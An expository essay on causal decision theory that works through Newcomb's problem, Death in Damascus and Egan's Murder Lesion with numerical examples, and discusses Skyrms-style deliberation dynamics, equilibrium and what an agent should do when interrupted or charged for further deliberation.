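# Causal decision theory for agents that must act before their deliberation settles

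## Causal decision theory when your own choice is evidence

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, given the agent's credences (degrees of belief) about facts that the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed the theory in the late 1970s and early 1980s, mostly in response to cases where an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss does not affect the second.

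To apply the theory, the agent sorts the ways the world might be into states. Each state settles all the facts that bear on the outcome and lie outside the agent's influence, and exactly one state is actual. The causal expected utility of an act A is then

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), with one term for every state K.

Here P(K) is the agent's credence in the state K, and u(A, K) is the value the agent puts on doing A in that state. This version comes from David Lewis; Brian Skyrms proposed a slightly more detailed one. A causal decision theorist chooses an act with the highest U. Evidential decision theorists, the main rivals, replace P(K) with P(K | A), the agent's credence in K given that they do A. Their formula therefore also favors an act for being evidence of a good state, even if the act does not cause that state.

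Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree most famously about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put either a million dollars or nothing into an opaque box. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both, and the predictor put the million in only if he foresaw that the agent would take one box. For a predictor who is right nine times in ten, Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, computes an evidential value of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking two. On the causal formula, taking two boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more than taking one, whatever the agent's credence that the million is there, because the choice cannot affect what is already in the opaque box.

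In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about its outcome, but this causes no trouble for causal decision theory. As the agent becomes more confident of taking both boxes, she also becomes more confident that the opaque box is empty. This is disappointing, but taking both boxes is still better by a thousand dollars than taking only the opaque one. Armendt (2019) observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that growing confidence in taking both boxes gives the agent no reason to think it better to do otherwise. In some other problems, growing confidence in one option does give the agent reason to think another is better.

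### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978), one of the founding papers of causal decision theory, adapted the best-known example from a much older story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night. The next day Death finds him there and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he had known all along that their appointment was in Aleppo.

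Gibbard and Harper then turn the story into a decision problem. Death fills in his appointment book weeks in advance from very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city where he will be. The man knows this, and he takes his being in either city as strong evidence that the book lists that city. He cannot influence what is already written in the book, so the problem has two states, one in which the book lists Damascus and one in which it lists Aleppo.

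Some numbers help. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the man be 90% confident, on the supposition that he goes to a given city, that the book names it. Write p for his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. He survives in Aleppo if the book names Damascus, and the other way round, so

U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p
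U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p.

Suppose he is sure that he will stay in Damascus, so that p is 0. Aleppo is then worth 9 to him and Damascus 1, so he should leave. But once he is sure that he will leave, p is 1, and Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo 1. If he then decides to stay after all, he can expect Aleppo to become the better option again.

Philosophers have a word for what both cities lack. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that one has chosen it, and neither city passes. This makes Death in Damascus an unstable problem, one in which leaning towards any act makes another act look better. (Evidential decision theorists have an easier time here. They value each city at 1 from the start, whatever the man expects to do, and they can be indifferent without any to-and-fro.)

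The man could decide by tossing a coin. If Death cannot foresee how the coin will land, a fifty-fifty mixture of the two journeys is ratifiable even though neither journey is. William Harper, the co-author of the original paper, argued for this solution in the 1980s. Paul Weirich had already described a Death who would know about the coin and find the man wherever he went. Armendt worries that adding an option to a problem is not the same as solving it, and one can share that worry even if Weirich's version seems fanciful. The discussion below assumes that the man has no coin.

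### Skyrms's loop

How the man rates his options depends on what he expects to do, and if he thinks of himself as at all rational, what he expects to do also depends on how he rates them. Skyrms based a model of deliberation on this circular dependence. The agent in his model has *act credences*, a probability for each act that it will end up performing that act, and it repeats two steps.

In the first step the agent calculates U for each act from its current credences about the states, then averages these values, weighting each by its act credence. Skyrms calls this average the utility of the status quo, because it is what the agent can expect given its current indecision. In the second step the agent shifts credence towards acts whose U is above the average and away from acts whose U is below it. A change in act credences is evidence about the states, so the agent revises its credences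 about the states too. In the simplest case it keeps its conditional credences fixed (90% for "the book names Aleppo, if I go there") and recomputes its credences about the states from these and the new act credences. Then it repeats the first step.

Skyrms does not insist on any particular rule for the second step. He asks only that the rule *seek the good*, for which Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives two conditions. The rule raises the probability of an act only if the act is better than the status quo, and it raises the total probability of all the acts that are better than the status quo. A great many rules qualify. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses this one as an illustration:

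new P(A) = P(A) · U(A) / Σ P(B) · U(B), with one term in the sum for every act B.

The denominator is the status quo, so an act that is 10% better than average gains 10% of its current credence. Harper discusses the same rule as the "Darwin dynamic", because Skyrms took it from models of evolution in which strategies that do better than average spread. The rule does not work with negative utilities, which is why death has a utility of zero in the example. It also cannot raise an act's credence from zero, so the agent must begin with some credence in every option. A man already certain that he will go to Aleppo would stay certain under this rule, even though Damascus would look eight units better to him.

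Let the man start out leaning towards Aleppo, with a credence of 0.6. The rule then takes him through the following rounds.

| Round | Credence that he goes to Aleppo | Credence that the book names Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.580 | 4.20 | 5.80 | 4.84 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 4.83 | 5.17 | 4.99 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 4.97 | 5.03 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 5.00 |

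The first update gives 0.6 × 4.20 / 4.84, or about 0.521. After that, each round leaves about a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. His credence also no longer oscillates. It falls towards 0.5 without crossing it, and if he had begun at 0.4, it would rise towards 0.5 in the same way.

A credence of 0.5 is the *equilibrium* of this problem. An equilibrium is a set of credences that the dynamics leaves unchanged. For a rule that seeks the good, this means that every act with positive probability has the same, maximal expected utility. At 0.5, both cities have an expected utility of 5, so the man has no reason to lean either way or to revise his view of the book. He still has to be somewhere tomorrow, and Joyce says that he is in a "picking" situation. To *pick* is to take one of several tied options without any reason to prefer it.

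Options can tie in utility even when the act credences are unequal, though the symmetry of the story hides this. Armendt mentions a variant in which travel is a nuisance. Suppose the ride to Aleppo costs the man one unit whether he lives or dies, and shift the scale so that the worst outcome is again zero. Damascus is now worth 2 + 8p, and Aleppo is still worth 9 − 8p. They tie when p is 7/16 (about 0.44). At that point he thinks he is somewhat more likely to stay than to go, yet he sees no advantage in staying. On Joyce's account, he may still pick either.

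### The view and its idealizations

The equilibrium-then-pick view, as this report calls it, applies when a choice is evidence about its own effects. It holds that a rational agent deliberates until its credences reach equilibrium, then chooses based on those credences and picks among any options that tie.

Joyce and Arntzenius (2008, *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*) hold views of this kind, while Armendt thinks that an agent may also act on credences that are still changing. All three draw on Skyrms's model, which idealizes a good deal. In the model, deliberation uses no resources, there is always time for more of it, and it converges. The agent can also compute the point where deliberation settles, and can predict itself well enough to have sensible credences about its own acts.

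Pacuit (2012), in lectures on Skyrms's work in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, states a theorem that if a rule seeks the good, and the credences about states respond continuously, then an equilibrium exists, and every other rule that seeks the good has the same one. This is why philosophers can talk about the equilibrium of a problem without first agreeing on a rule. But the theorem does not guarantee that a given rule will take the agent to the equilibrium. Skyrms's other favourite rule, which he adapted from a construction of John Nash's, has a caution setting that slows the agent's adjustments as it increases. On the figures above, a setting of 1, which gives the basic form of the rule, sends the man's credence from 0.600 to 0.306, then to 0.780, then to 0.174, while a setting of 10 brings it smoothly to equilibrium. Armendt notes that adjustment in continuous time always converges in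 Death in Damascus, and that step-by-step adjustment can oscillate unless the steps shrink; the difficulties are more serious with three or more options.

The agent might skip the rounds and solve for the equilibrium directly. This took one line of algebra for the costly ride to Aleppo, but only because that problem had two acts, two states and convenient numbers. Armendt thinks that an agent with a duty to find its equilibrium would face a very hard task in most problems that lack such symmetry. Even an agent that deliberates in rounds must decide when it is close enough to the equilibrium. In exact arithmetic, the man who starts at 0.6 never reaches 0.5. After any finite number of rounds, Damascus is still slightly better, and a strict maximizer would have to go there. Pacuit mentions that computer implementations of Skyrms's model stop at a "satisficing level", a threshold below which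 the program ignores the remaining differences. The tie that the agent breaks by picking then depends partly on where someone set the threshold.

Self-prediction is the most contested of the five. Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent has no credences about what it will do while it is making up its mind. If he is right, Skyrms's loop cannot start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replies that a deliberating agent may have such credences, but that they cannot be measured in the usual way, by offering bets. A bet on the agent's own act gives it a reason to perform that act, much as a thermometer can warm the liquid it measures. That seems a fair reply to worries about measurement, but the agent's self-knowledge is still limited, and the reply doesn't settle how much it can have.

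Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, considers an agent that will learn something, update on it and then maximize expected utility. Skyrms proves that if the agent knows this in advance, and also knows which act it will choose for each thing it might learn, including how it will break ties, then it must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. Death in Damascus has no ratifiable act, so no agent facing that problem can know all this about itself. Skyrms makes the point with a problem of the same form, in which a "mean demon" takes the place of Death, and remarks that self-knowledge "flirts with paradox".

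The man in equilibrium escapes the paradox because he does not know how he will break the tie. If he could foresee that he would pick Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo would jump from 0.5 to 0.9, and he would no longer have a tie to break. So the equilibrium-then-pick view needs an agent that tracks its own leanings closely but cannot foresee how it will break a tie. A person can perhaps meet this condition easily, but an agent that always takes the first option on the list, and knows that it does, would find it harder.

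The case for continuing to deliberate rests on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which Skyrms generalized. An agent who can learn something relevant before choosing expects to do at least as well by learning it first, as long as the learning is free. Each round of deliberation counts as learning, because the agent finds out how the options look now. The argument doesn't hold if the learning isn't free. Skyrms recognized this in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), where the deliberator feeds new information back into its credences "processing costs permitting", in a passage that both Harper and Pacuit reproduce.

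Defenders of equilibrium can reply that they never meant the loop as instructions. Joyce calls talk of deliberation "a crutch" and says that equilibrium is what matters; Armendt quotes Arntzenius using the same word. Huttegger concedes that full information is "a tall order" for real deliberators, for whom thinking always takes some time or effort, but he assumes it because he wants to compare causal and evidential decision theory at their best. That idealization is reasonable for his purpose, but it is less helpful to an agent who wants to know what to choose and has limited time to think.

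How long the agent needs depends on details that don't affect which choice is right. If survival is worth 100 and death 90, the man's preferences are the same as before, but one round of Joyce's rule now moves him only from 0.600 to 0.596. In Newcomb's problem, with dollars for utilities, a 90% accurate predictor and even credences at the start, the same rule takes roughly a thousand rounds to make the agent 99% confident of taking both boxes. Harper complains about this sort of slowness. In one of his examples, a player learns everything relevant in the first round, yet the rule takes eight rounds to raise the credence in the obviously better act from 0.5 to 0.995. He thinks a rational agent should take a shortcut when it can learn nothing from further rounds.

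Stopping deliberation early is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes has the higher expected utility in every round and the agent does what it would have done anyway. For the man in Damascus, the option that is ahead when he stops depends on where he started. If he starts with a probability of 0.6 of going to Aleppo and has time for only one round, he ends at 0.521, with Damascus ahead by a third of a unit. If he starts at 0.4, Aleppo is ahead by the same amount.

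## Murder Lesion: an agent interrupted before its credences settle

Death in Damascus does not specify which way the man leans when he begins to deliberate. In Murder Lesion, a similar problem, the agent can take her starting credences from population statistics. The philosopher Andy Egan published Murder Lesion in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory.

In Egan's story, Mary is debating whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she shoots and hits, but very badly if she shoots and misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life. Mary is a trained shot, and she is fairly confident she won't shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

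In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) makes Alfred a despot whose death would benefit the whole country, and assigns numbers to the case. Of every hundred people in Mary's population, twenty have the lesion. Sixteen of those twenty shoot, but they always miss. Of the eighty without the lesion, only eight shoot, and they always hit. Killing Alfred is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and refraining 0. Mary knows all this and regards herself as a random member of the population.

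Mary therefore begins with a credence of 0.20 that she has the lesion and 0.24 that she will shoot. On those credences, U(shoot) is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is higher than the 0 for refraining. But neither act is ratifiable. Sixteen of the twenty-four shooters have the lesion, so if Mary supposes that she shoots, her chance of having it is two-thirds and shooting is worth −16.7. If she supposes that she refrains, the chance is only 4 in 76, or 1/19, and shooting would be worth 7.9.

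Egan found it clear that Mary should refrain. He took causal decision theory to require the act with the best expected outcome on the agent's *initial* views about what causes what, and he concluded that the theory sometimes favors an act the agent confidently expects to turn out worse. Armendt calls his answer the Simple Response. Mary's initial credences do favor shooting, but with those credences she doesn't expect to miss. She comes to expect to miss only as she becomes confident that she will shoot, and by then causal decision theory favors refraining. Egan has applied a verdict based on Mary's initial credences to an act she would perform with different ones.

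This seems right as a reply to Egan. Armendt also suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping after one step of deliberation, although a second step would bring shooting back into favor. He objects that Egan gives no reason for stopping there. An agent who runs out of time does have a reason to stop at whatever step she has reached, but that reason has nothing to do with whether the step is a good place to stop.

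### Mary's path

To see where she might be, let Mary follow the update rule that Joyce uses as an illustration, and let her keep her credence in the lesion fixed at 2/3 given that she shoots and 1/19 given that she refrains. Write s for her credence that she will shoot. Then

P(lesion) = (2/3) · s + (1/19) · (1 − s)
U(shoot) = 10 − 40 · P(lesion)
new s = s · (U(shoot) + 30) / (s · U(shoot) + 30).

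The 30s shift the scale so that the worst outcome is zero, as the rule requires. The figures in the table are calculated here from Joyce's numbers.

| Round | Credence that she shoots | Credence that she has the lesion | U(shoot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.219 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.242 | 0.34 |
| Limit | 9/28 (0.321) | 0.250 | 0 |

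While shooting is ahead, each round makes Mary a little more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion, which makes shooting look a little less good. Late in the deliberation, each round closes about 18% of the remaining gap, but shooting is still ahead after any finite number of rounds and ties with refraining only in the limit. If Mary had begun above 9/28, say at 0.4, refraining would have been ahead by 1.9 and stayed ahead in every later round.

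How far she gets depends on arbitrary choices. The details of the update rule matter a great deal for an agent who stops early, though they matter little for the location of the equilibrium or, as Joyce remarks, for his purposes. As with the man in Damascus, merely shifting the utility scale would change her pace. The basic form of the rule that Skyrms adapted from Nash sends her from 0.240 to 0.698 and then to 0.094, so she should refrain if interrupted after one round and shoot if interrupted after two. An agent who starts at 0.24 should therefore shoot at every finite step only if her rule is gentle, meaning that it never overshoots.

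Whether Mary should shoot also depends on how she connects her act to the lesion. In his 2009 talk, Joyce distinguishes the "free" updating used in the table from "constrained" updating. A free updater holds fixed the probability of the lesion given each act, while a constrained updater holds fixed the probability of each act given the lesion or its absence. However strongly a constrained updater leans towards shooting, she still thinks her chance of shooting is 10% if she lacks the lesion. With these numbers, both agents reach the tie when they are 25% confident of having the lesion, but the constrained updater is then 27.5% confident that she will shoot, and the free updater 32.1%. If time runs out when each is 30% confident that she will shoot, the free updater is below her tie and should shoot, while the constrained updater is above hers and should refrain.

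Joyce leaned towards constrained updating in 2009, though he admitted he had no principled argument against the alternative. In the 2012 paper he objects that constrained updating doesn't suit an agent who thinks of herself as free. If missing were worth 1 instead of −30, shooting would be better with or without the lesion, yet a constrained updater could never become more than 80% confident that she would shoot.

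Many people feel that Mary should refrain. Joyce suspects this is because refraining looks like the status quo, which people are often more reluctant to gamble with than their beliefs and values warrant. To illustrate this, he subtracts 10 from every payoff and changes the story to match. Alfred is now on his way to murder ten people. Mary can save them by killing him, but a miss would make things even worse. Refraining feels less comfortable in this version, although the differences between the payoffs are the same.

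Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, leaves open whether such caution is a mistake. Solomon draws on Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent may give better outcomes less weight than their probabilities, and considers an agent who squares those probabilities. If Mary does the same, shooting is initially worth −30 + 40 × 0.8², or −4.4. The credence at which she is indifferent falls to about 0.13, below her starting point of 0.24, so on the illustrative rule she should refrain whenever someone interrupts her. At equilibrium she would be indifferent, like the risk-neutral Mary.

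### A rational agent with nothing left to finish

Defenders of dynamic deliberation usually set interruptions aside. Solomon, for instance, assumes in summarizing the approach that nothing external will force a choice. Arntzenius denies that an ideally rational agent could be interrupted, since she has no deliberation left to finish. In a passage Armendt quotes, Arntzenius asks how such an agent could have the "wrong" credences at any stage and proposes that "a rational person must always be in a state of deliberational equilibrium".

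Joyce argues for much the same conclusion in a footnote. Mary's initial credences and values logically imply that shooting is worth 2, so a perfectly rational Mary already knows this. She also believes that she is free and that she maximizes expected utility, so she cannot think she is only 24% likely to do the better act. On this argument, no perfectly rational free agent could have the credences that Murder Lesion starts with, so Egan's objection does not arise. Joyce adds that less than perfect agents have to reason their way to equilibrium.

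Suppose that Mary runs out of time and has to act after one round, at a credence of 0.252. Arntzenius's requirement implies that she should have different credences, but it doesn't rank her two acts given the credences she has, which is what she needs. The requirement could be read as advice to skip the rounds and go straight to equilibrium. That would be easy in Murder Lesion, because the acts tie when 10 − 40 · P(lesion) = 0, so Mary can work out that P(lesion) is 25% at equilibrium without knowing anything about who shoots. But she would need time for the algebra, and an agent without that time would still need to know which act to choose given her current credences.

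There is also some doubt about what Arntzenius's agent gains by being at equilibrium. He wants her to avoid decisions she can foresee regretting. She can foresee regretting either shooting or refraining, so he has her make a *mixed decision*, which assigns a probability to each act. Armendt explains that Arntzenius identifies mixed decisions with states of belief, so if Mary acts while 9/28 confident that she will shoot, she makes the mixed decision that gives shooting a probability of 9/28. If a mixed decision is worth the average of the acts it mixes, this one is worth 0, as both acts are, and Mary has no reason to wish she had decided otherwise.

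Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this average is the wrong figure whenever the state of the world is correlated with the act the agent finally performs. He illustrates this with bets about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who belong to the same species, though nobody knows whether they are cats or dogs. A bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But an agreement to bet that Tim is a dog if Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom turns out to be a dog, is certain to lose.

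Mary's mixed decision has the same fault. It gives her a 6/28 probability of shooting with the lesion and a 3/28 probability of shooting without it, so it is worth (6/28) × (−30) + (3/28) × 10, or about −5.4. Shooting and not shooting are each worth 0 by her equilibrium credences, so she would regret the mixed decision as soon as she made it.

Plommer thinks Joyce may be able to justify the equilibrium credences on other grounds, but Plommer's objection removes a reason for thinking that an interrupted agent is in a worse position than one who finishes deliberating. If every option is regrettable even at equilibrium, the prospect of regret gives Mary no reason to avoid acting early. Armendt, who lets her act before equilibrium, is untroubled by foreseen regret for a similar reason, since every plain act in such a problem involves it.

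### Evidence that costs nothing

Joyce's published argument rests on two principles. *Current Evaluation* requires an agent to evaluate her acts at any time by their causal expected utilities, using her credences at that time. It leaves open whether she should act on those evaluations. *Full Information* adds that she should act on them only if her credences incorporate all the evidence that is "freely available" to her and relevant to what her acts are likely to cause.

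Joyce explains the second principle with a hand of blackjack. A player has seen the dealer's eight and one of her own cards, a seven, but hasn't looked at her other card. She should stand if her cards total 17 or more and ask for another if they total 16 or less. She works out that her chance of having at least 17 is 0.4, so asking for another card has the better expected payoff. Even if her calculation is correct, she would be foolish to act on it when she could look at her card. Joyce thinks Mary would make the same mistake if she shot or refrained straight away. She can easily find out that shooting is worth 2 to her. This makes her more confident that she will shoot, which bears on whether she has the lesion.

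More time would let the card player finish taking in her evidence, because she has only one card to look at. Mary would still not be finished, because each time she takes into account how her options compare, she changes the comparison and has something new to take into account. However many rounds she completes, the comparison she acts on is evidence that her credences don't yet reflect. Looking at the card may also change what the player should do, whereas on the path in the table, no further round puts refraining ahead for Mary.

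Taken literally, Full Information forbids an agent to act while she is ignoring free evidence, so it gives some guidance even when deliberation has a cost, where Armendt calls it "silent". If Mary has no time for another round, the evidence from that round isn't freely available, so she isn't ignoring anything the principle covers. Joyce says that, under the two principles together, an agent should act on her current utilities just when her credences reflect all the available information. If no second round is available, Mary's credences meet this condition after one round, and she should shoot. So for an agent who simply runs out of time, Joyce's principles seem to give the same answer as Armendt's.

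They don't address whether Mary should deliberate for another round if she has the time but doing so takes effort. Full Information provides no way to weigh evidence against effort. Armendt expects Joyce to agree that acting early can be rational when further thought takes enough effort, and he suggests treating such cases as exceptions to Joyce's account, which concerns more idealized agents.

Joyce's 2009 talk contains a stricter condition, *Belief in Rationality*, under which an agent should act on her utilities only if they are consistent with her being highly confident that she will maximize expected utility. The condition does not mention free evidence. Mary fails it in every row of the table but the last, because shooting has the higher expected utility and she thinks she is more likely than not to refrain. At equilibrium she meets it trivially, because whatever she does maximizes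 expected utility. If the condition applies to every agent, Mary is not permitted to act on her utilities when she is interrupted before equilibrium, and Joyce's position does conflict with Armendt's.

Plommer reads the 2012 paper as resting on this kind of inconsistency among an agent's beliefs, but adds that the argument assumes she can correct it without loss. That reading is sensible. Mary's beliefs are somewhat inconsistent when time runs out, but forbidding her to act on them gives her nothing better to act on.

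A more basic doubt is whether Mary's calculation gives her any evidence about the lesion, and Joyce grants that it might not. Suppose that, at the moment of choice, a device in her brain produces the lesion at random with probability 0.2. Her preference for shooting would then be no evidence about her aim. However confident she became that she would shoot, shooting would still be worth 2, so she should shoot. Joyce sets such versions aside because they pose no problem for causal decision theory, and stipulates that in Egan's problem the preference is evidence of the lesion.

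The stipulation is hard to reconcile with the statistics. Anyone in Mary's population who knows the same facts and has the same values will calculate the same 2, whether or not they have the lesion, so the result can't help identify who has it. If they all deliberate to equilibrium, each will be 25% confident of having a condition that 20% of them have. Joyce could reply that people differ in how strongly such a result moves them, and that Mary learns something by noticing how strongly it moves her. But then she would need introspection, not just arithmetic, to get the evidence.

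### Acting on the credences one has

On Armendt's own view, which he calls unadorned causal decision theory, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility on the agent's credences when she stops deliberating, whether or not they are in equilibrium. She may stop because she is tired, has other things to do, or is interrupted, or because her credences have settled. If Mary stops on the path in the table, she should shoot. If she has reached the tie, she may shoot or not.

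This is the only one of the three views that Mary can follow without first working out what her evidence will turn out to be. The worry is that it lets her starting point decide too much. Two people could have the same values and the same view of the lesion's effects, and differ only in how confident they are at the start that they will shoot, with one at 24% and the other at 40%. If someone interrupts both at once, then on this view the first should shoot and the second should refrain.

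In Joyce's version of the problem, this is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the 24% is based on how common the lesion is. If 30% of the population had the lesion and nothing else about the case changed, Mary would begin 31% confident that she would shoot. Shooting would then be worth −2, so she should refrain. It is a sensible response to evidence to shoot when few people have the lesion and refrain when many do.

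If the lesion's frequency is between 4% and 60%, and the other statistics are as Joyce gives them, neither act is ratifiable and the two acts tie when Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 25%. The frequency then affects only how confident she is, at equilibrium, that she will shoot. She is 84% confident if 5% of people have the lesion and 10% confident if half of them do. In both cases Joyce would let her pick either act. Oddly, an agent who stops deliberating at once makes more use of the population figures than one who continues to equilibrium, and it isn't obvious that the agent who stops is the one making a mistake. The worry about starting points is stronger in Death in Damascus, where the man may have only a passing inclination to go on.

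A second difficulty is that an interrupted agent can be wrong about what she would do. Harper suggests that an agent's act credences at any stage are her best estimate of how likely she would be to perform each act if forced to choose then. After one round, Mary's credence in shooting is 0.252. But if she follows Armendt's rule and has to choose at that point, she will certainly shoot, because shooting has the higher expected utility. So her estimate is badly wrong, and she is in a position to know it.

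This does no harm if the interruption takes her by surprise. Suppose instead she knows that a bell will ring after the first round and that she will then do whichever option is ahead. She can predict that she will shoot. If she takes this into account, she becomes two-thirds confident that she has the lesion, the expected utility of shooting falls to −16.7, and refraining is ahead when the bell rings. If she also predicts that she will refrain, shooting is ahead again. What she should do now depends on how many of these predictions she takes into account before the bell.

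Armendt could accept this, because he holds that each verdict is correct for the credences it rests on, and that a change of verdict is an update that doesn't show the earlier verdict was wrong. The reply is consistent, but it means his rule works most smoothly for agents who don't know when they will have to stop or don't apply the rule to themselves in advance. That often describes a person in a hurry, but not a planner that sets its own time limit and knows its own rule for choosing.

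### What an early choice loses

Stopping early matters in practice only to the extent that it leaves Mary worse off. By the standard that Joyce and Arntzenius prefer, it doesn't, because shooting and refraining are both worth 0 at equilibrium. If Mary shoots after one round because shooting was ahead by 1.71, she does something that she could permissibly have picked after infinitely many rounds. The same goes for someone who starts at 0.4 and refrains. Joyce writes of the finished deliberator, "You can't go wrong in Murder Lesion, whatever you do", and by equilibrium utilities the unfinished one can't go wrong either. The views agree that a fully rational agent might perform Mary's act, but disagree about whether her reasons were good enough when she acted.

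Skyrms made a related point about players of a game in his 1990 book, in a passage that Armendt quotes. He called the time at which a player must act the "moment of truth". He wrote that if it comes before equilibrium, a player without special knowledge is no more likely to respond worse than better. The expected utilities she has just calculated may differ from those that hold when she acts, but they are "in a sense the decisionmaker's best estimate of them".

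The proviso about special knowledge matters in Mary's case. If she knows her deliberation rule, she knows that the 2.00 in the first row will fall to 1.71 in the next and keep falling, so 2.00 is not her best estimate of what shooting will be worth at any later round. She can still rely on the sign of shooting's advantage, which shrinks along the path in the table but never reverses. Correcting for the drift would change how strongly she prefers shooting, but not whether she prefers it. On the jumpier rule that Skyrms took from Nash, the sign reverses from one round to the next, so the order of her options after one round is a poor guide to their order after two.

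Egan would presumably reject equilibrium utilities as the measure of what Mary loses. In Joyce's population, two in three shooters miss, and shooters average −16.7, while those who refrain get 0. Causal decision theorists reply that shooters do badly because so many of them already had the lesion, which their choice did nothing to cause. Whichever side is right, haste does not explain the shooters' losses, since someone who deliberates all the way to equilibrium and then picks shooting belongs to the same group as someone who shoots after one round.

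An early choice is harmless here because Murder Lesion has only two acts, and both keep a positive probability at equilibrium. Armendt proposes that an agent who foresees such a tie should pick without deliberating further. He notes that with more options, some may be ruled out by the time deliberation settles. An agent who stops early could then choose one she would have rejected with more time.

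## Death in Damascus with a charge for thinking or for staying undecided

Unlike Mary, an agent who loses utility with each round of deliberation can choose when to stop, so he has one more decision to make. The man in Damascus values survival at 10 and death at 0, thinks Death's book is right nine times in ten about where he will be, and starts out 60% confident that he will go to Aleppo. Suppose each round of deliberation now reduces his payoff by c units, which might represent lost daylight or rising travel costs.

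Armendt sketches this enlarged problem in a footnote. At any point the agent compares doing one act, doing the other, and seeking more information before a later decision with the same three options. Armendt says it is rational to continue deliberating when doing so, together with whatever comes of it, has at least as much expected utility as acting now. He doesn't develop the theory of such comparisons, but refers the reader to Skyrms's chapter on the value of knowledge.

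### What free information is worth

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, an essay that shares the chapter's title, starts from I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The agent can choose now, or first perform a free experiment with several possible results e. On the causal formula, the two plans are worth

choose now: max over acts A of Σ P(K) · u(A, K)
experiment first: Σ P(e) · [max over acts A of Σ P(K | e) · u(A, K)].

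The sums over K cover the states, and the outer sum in the second line covers the results. An agent who chooses now must pick a single act without knowing the result. An agent who experiments first can still take that act whatever the result, but can also switch when the result favors a different one. So the second figure is never lower than the first, and it is higher if the agent's best act depends on the result.

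Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the experiment does not change the states or the available acts. Lighting a match to test whether it is dry, for example, violates this assumption because it uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its credences properly and then choose the best act. The theorem fails for evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist who is offered a free look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem should refuse, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

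The theorem holds in causal decision theory, and Skyrms concludes that a causal decision theorist should take in whatever information deliberation produces, unless processing it takes too many resources. A policy of choosing from equilibrium is then "almost a consequence of the expected utility principle". He says "almost" partly because computation takes resources, but also for a reason that applies even when it takes none. One more round of deliberation may be worthwhile at every stage even though a policy of always taking one more is not. An agent who followed that policy with an endless supply of information would never act. Skyrms therefore wants the agent to evaluate a deliberation strategy as a whole, including the chance that it ends in no decision.

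He also requires the strategy to satisfy what he calls condition M. Roughly, an agent's present credence in anything must equal the average of the credences it expects to have when it finishes deliberating. This rules out deliberation whose course the agent can foresee, because an agent that knows what its final credence will be must already hold that credence.

The man in Damascus breaks this condition if he knows his own update rule. Under Joyce's illustrative rule, he knows that one round will take him from 0.600 to 0.521. By condition M he should be at 0.521 already, and by the same reasoning at 0.504, and so on down to 0.5. This is another argument for the claim by Joyce and Arntzenius that an ideal agent has no deliberating to do. A man who is still at 0.6 breaks the condition, so Good's theorem gives him no reason to think further.

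His own figures give him no reason to buy even one round of deliberation either, however small c is. On his present credences, going to Damascus at once is worth 5.80 and going to Aleppo 4.20. If he plans to reach equilibrium and then pick a city at even odds, independently of the book, the plan is worth 5.00, so he would lose 0.80 even if deliberation were free. If he plans instead to deliberate for a few rounds and then choose whichever city is ahead, he will still go to Damascus, so the rounds he pays for would change nothing. On equilibrium credences, either city is worth 5 if he chooses now and 5 minus the charge if he deliberates first.

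Other kinds of information would be worth a charge. Suppose he could read the notes Death worked from, and could learn from them which city is in the book with 80% reliability, whatever he then does. At equilibrium he would gain 3 units by reading them, since he could go to the other city and expect 8. Ahmed and Salow explain why in *Don't Look Now*. They argue that the sound advice behind Good's theorem is to make your act depend on the true answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing so. Reading the notes would make where he goes depend on which city is in the book, whereas going over his own leanings makes it depend on those leanings, which Death has already taken into account.

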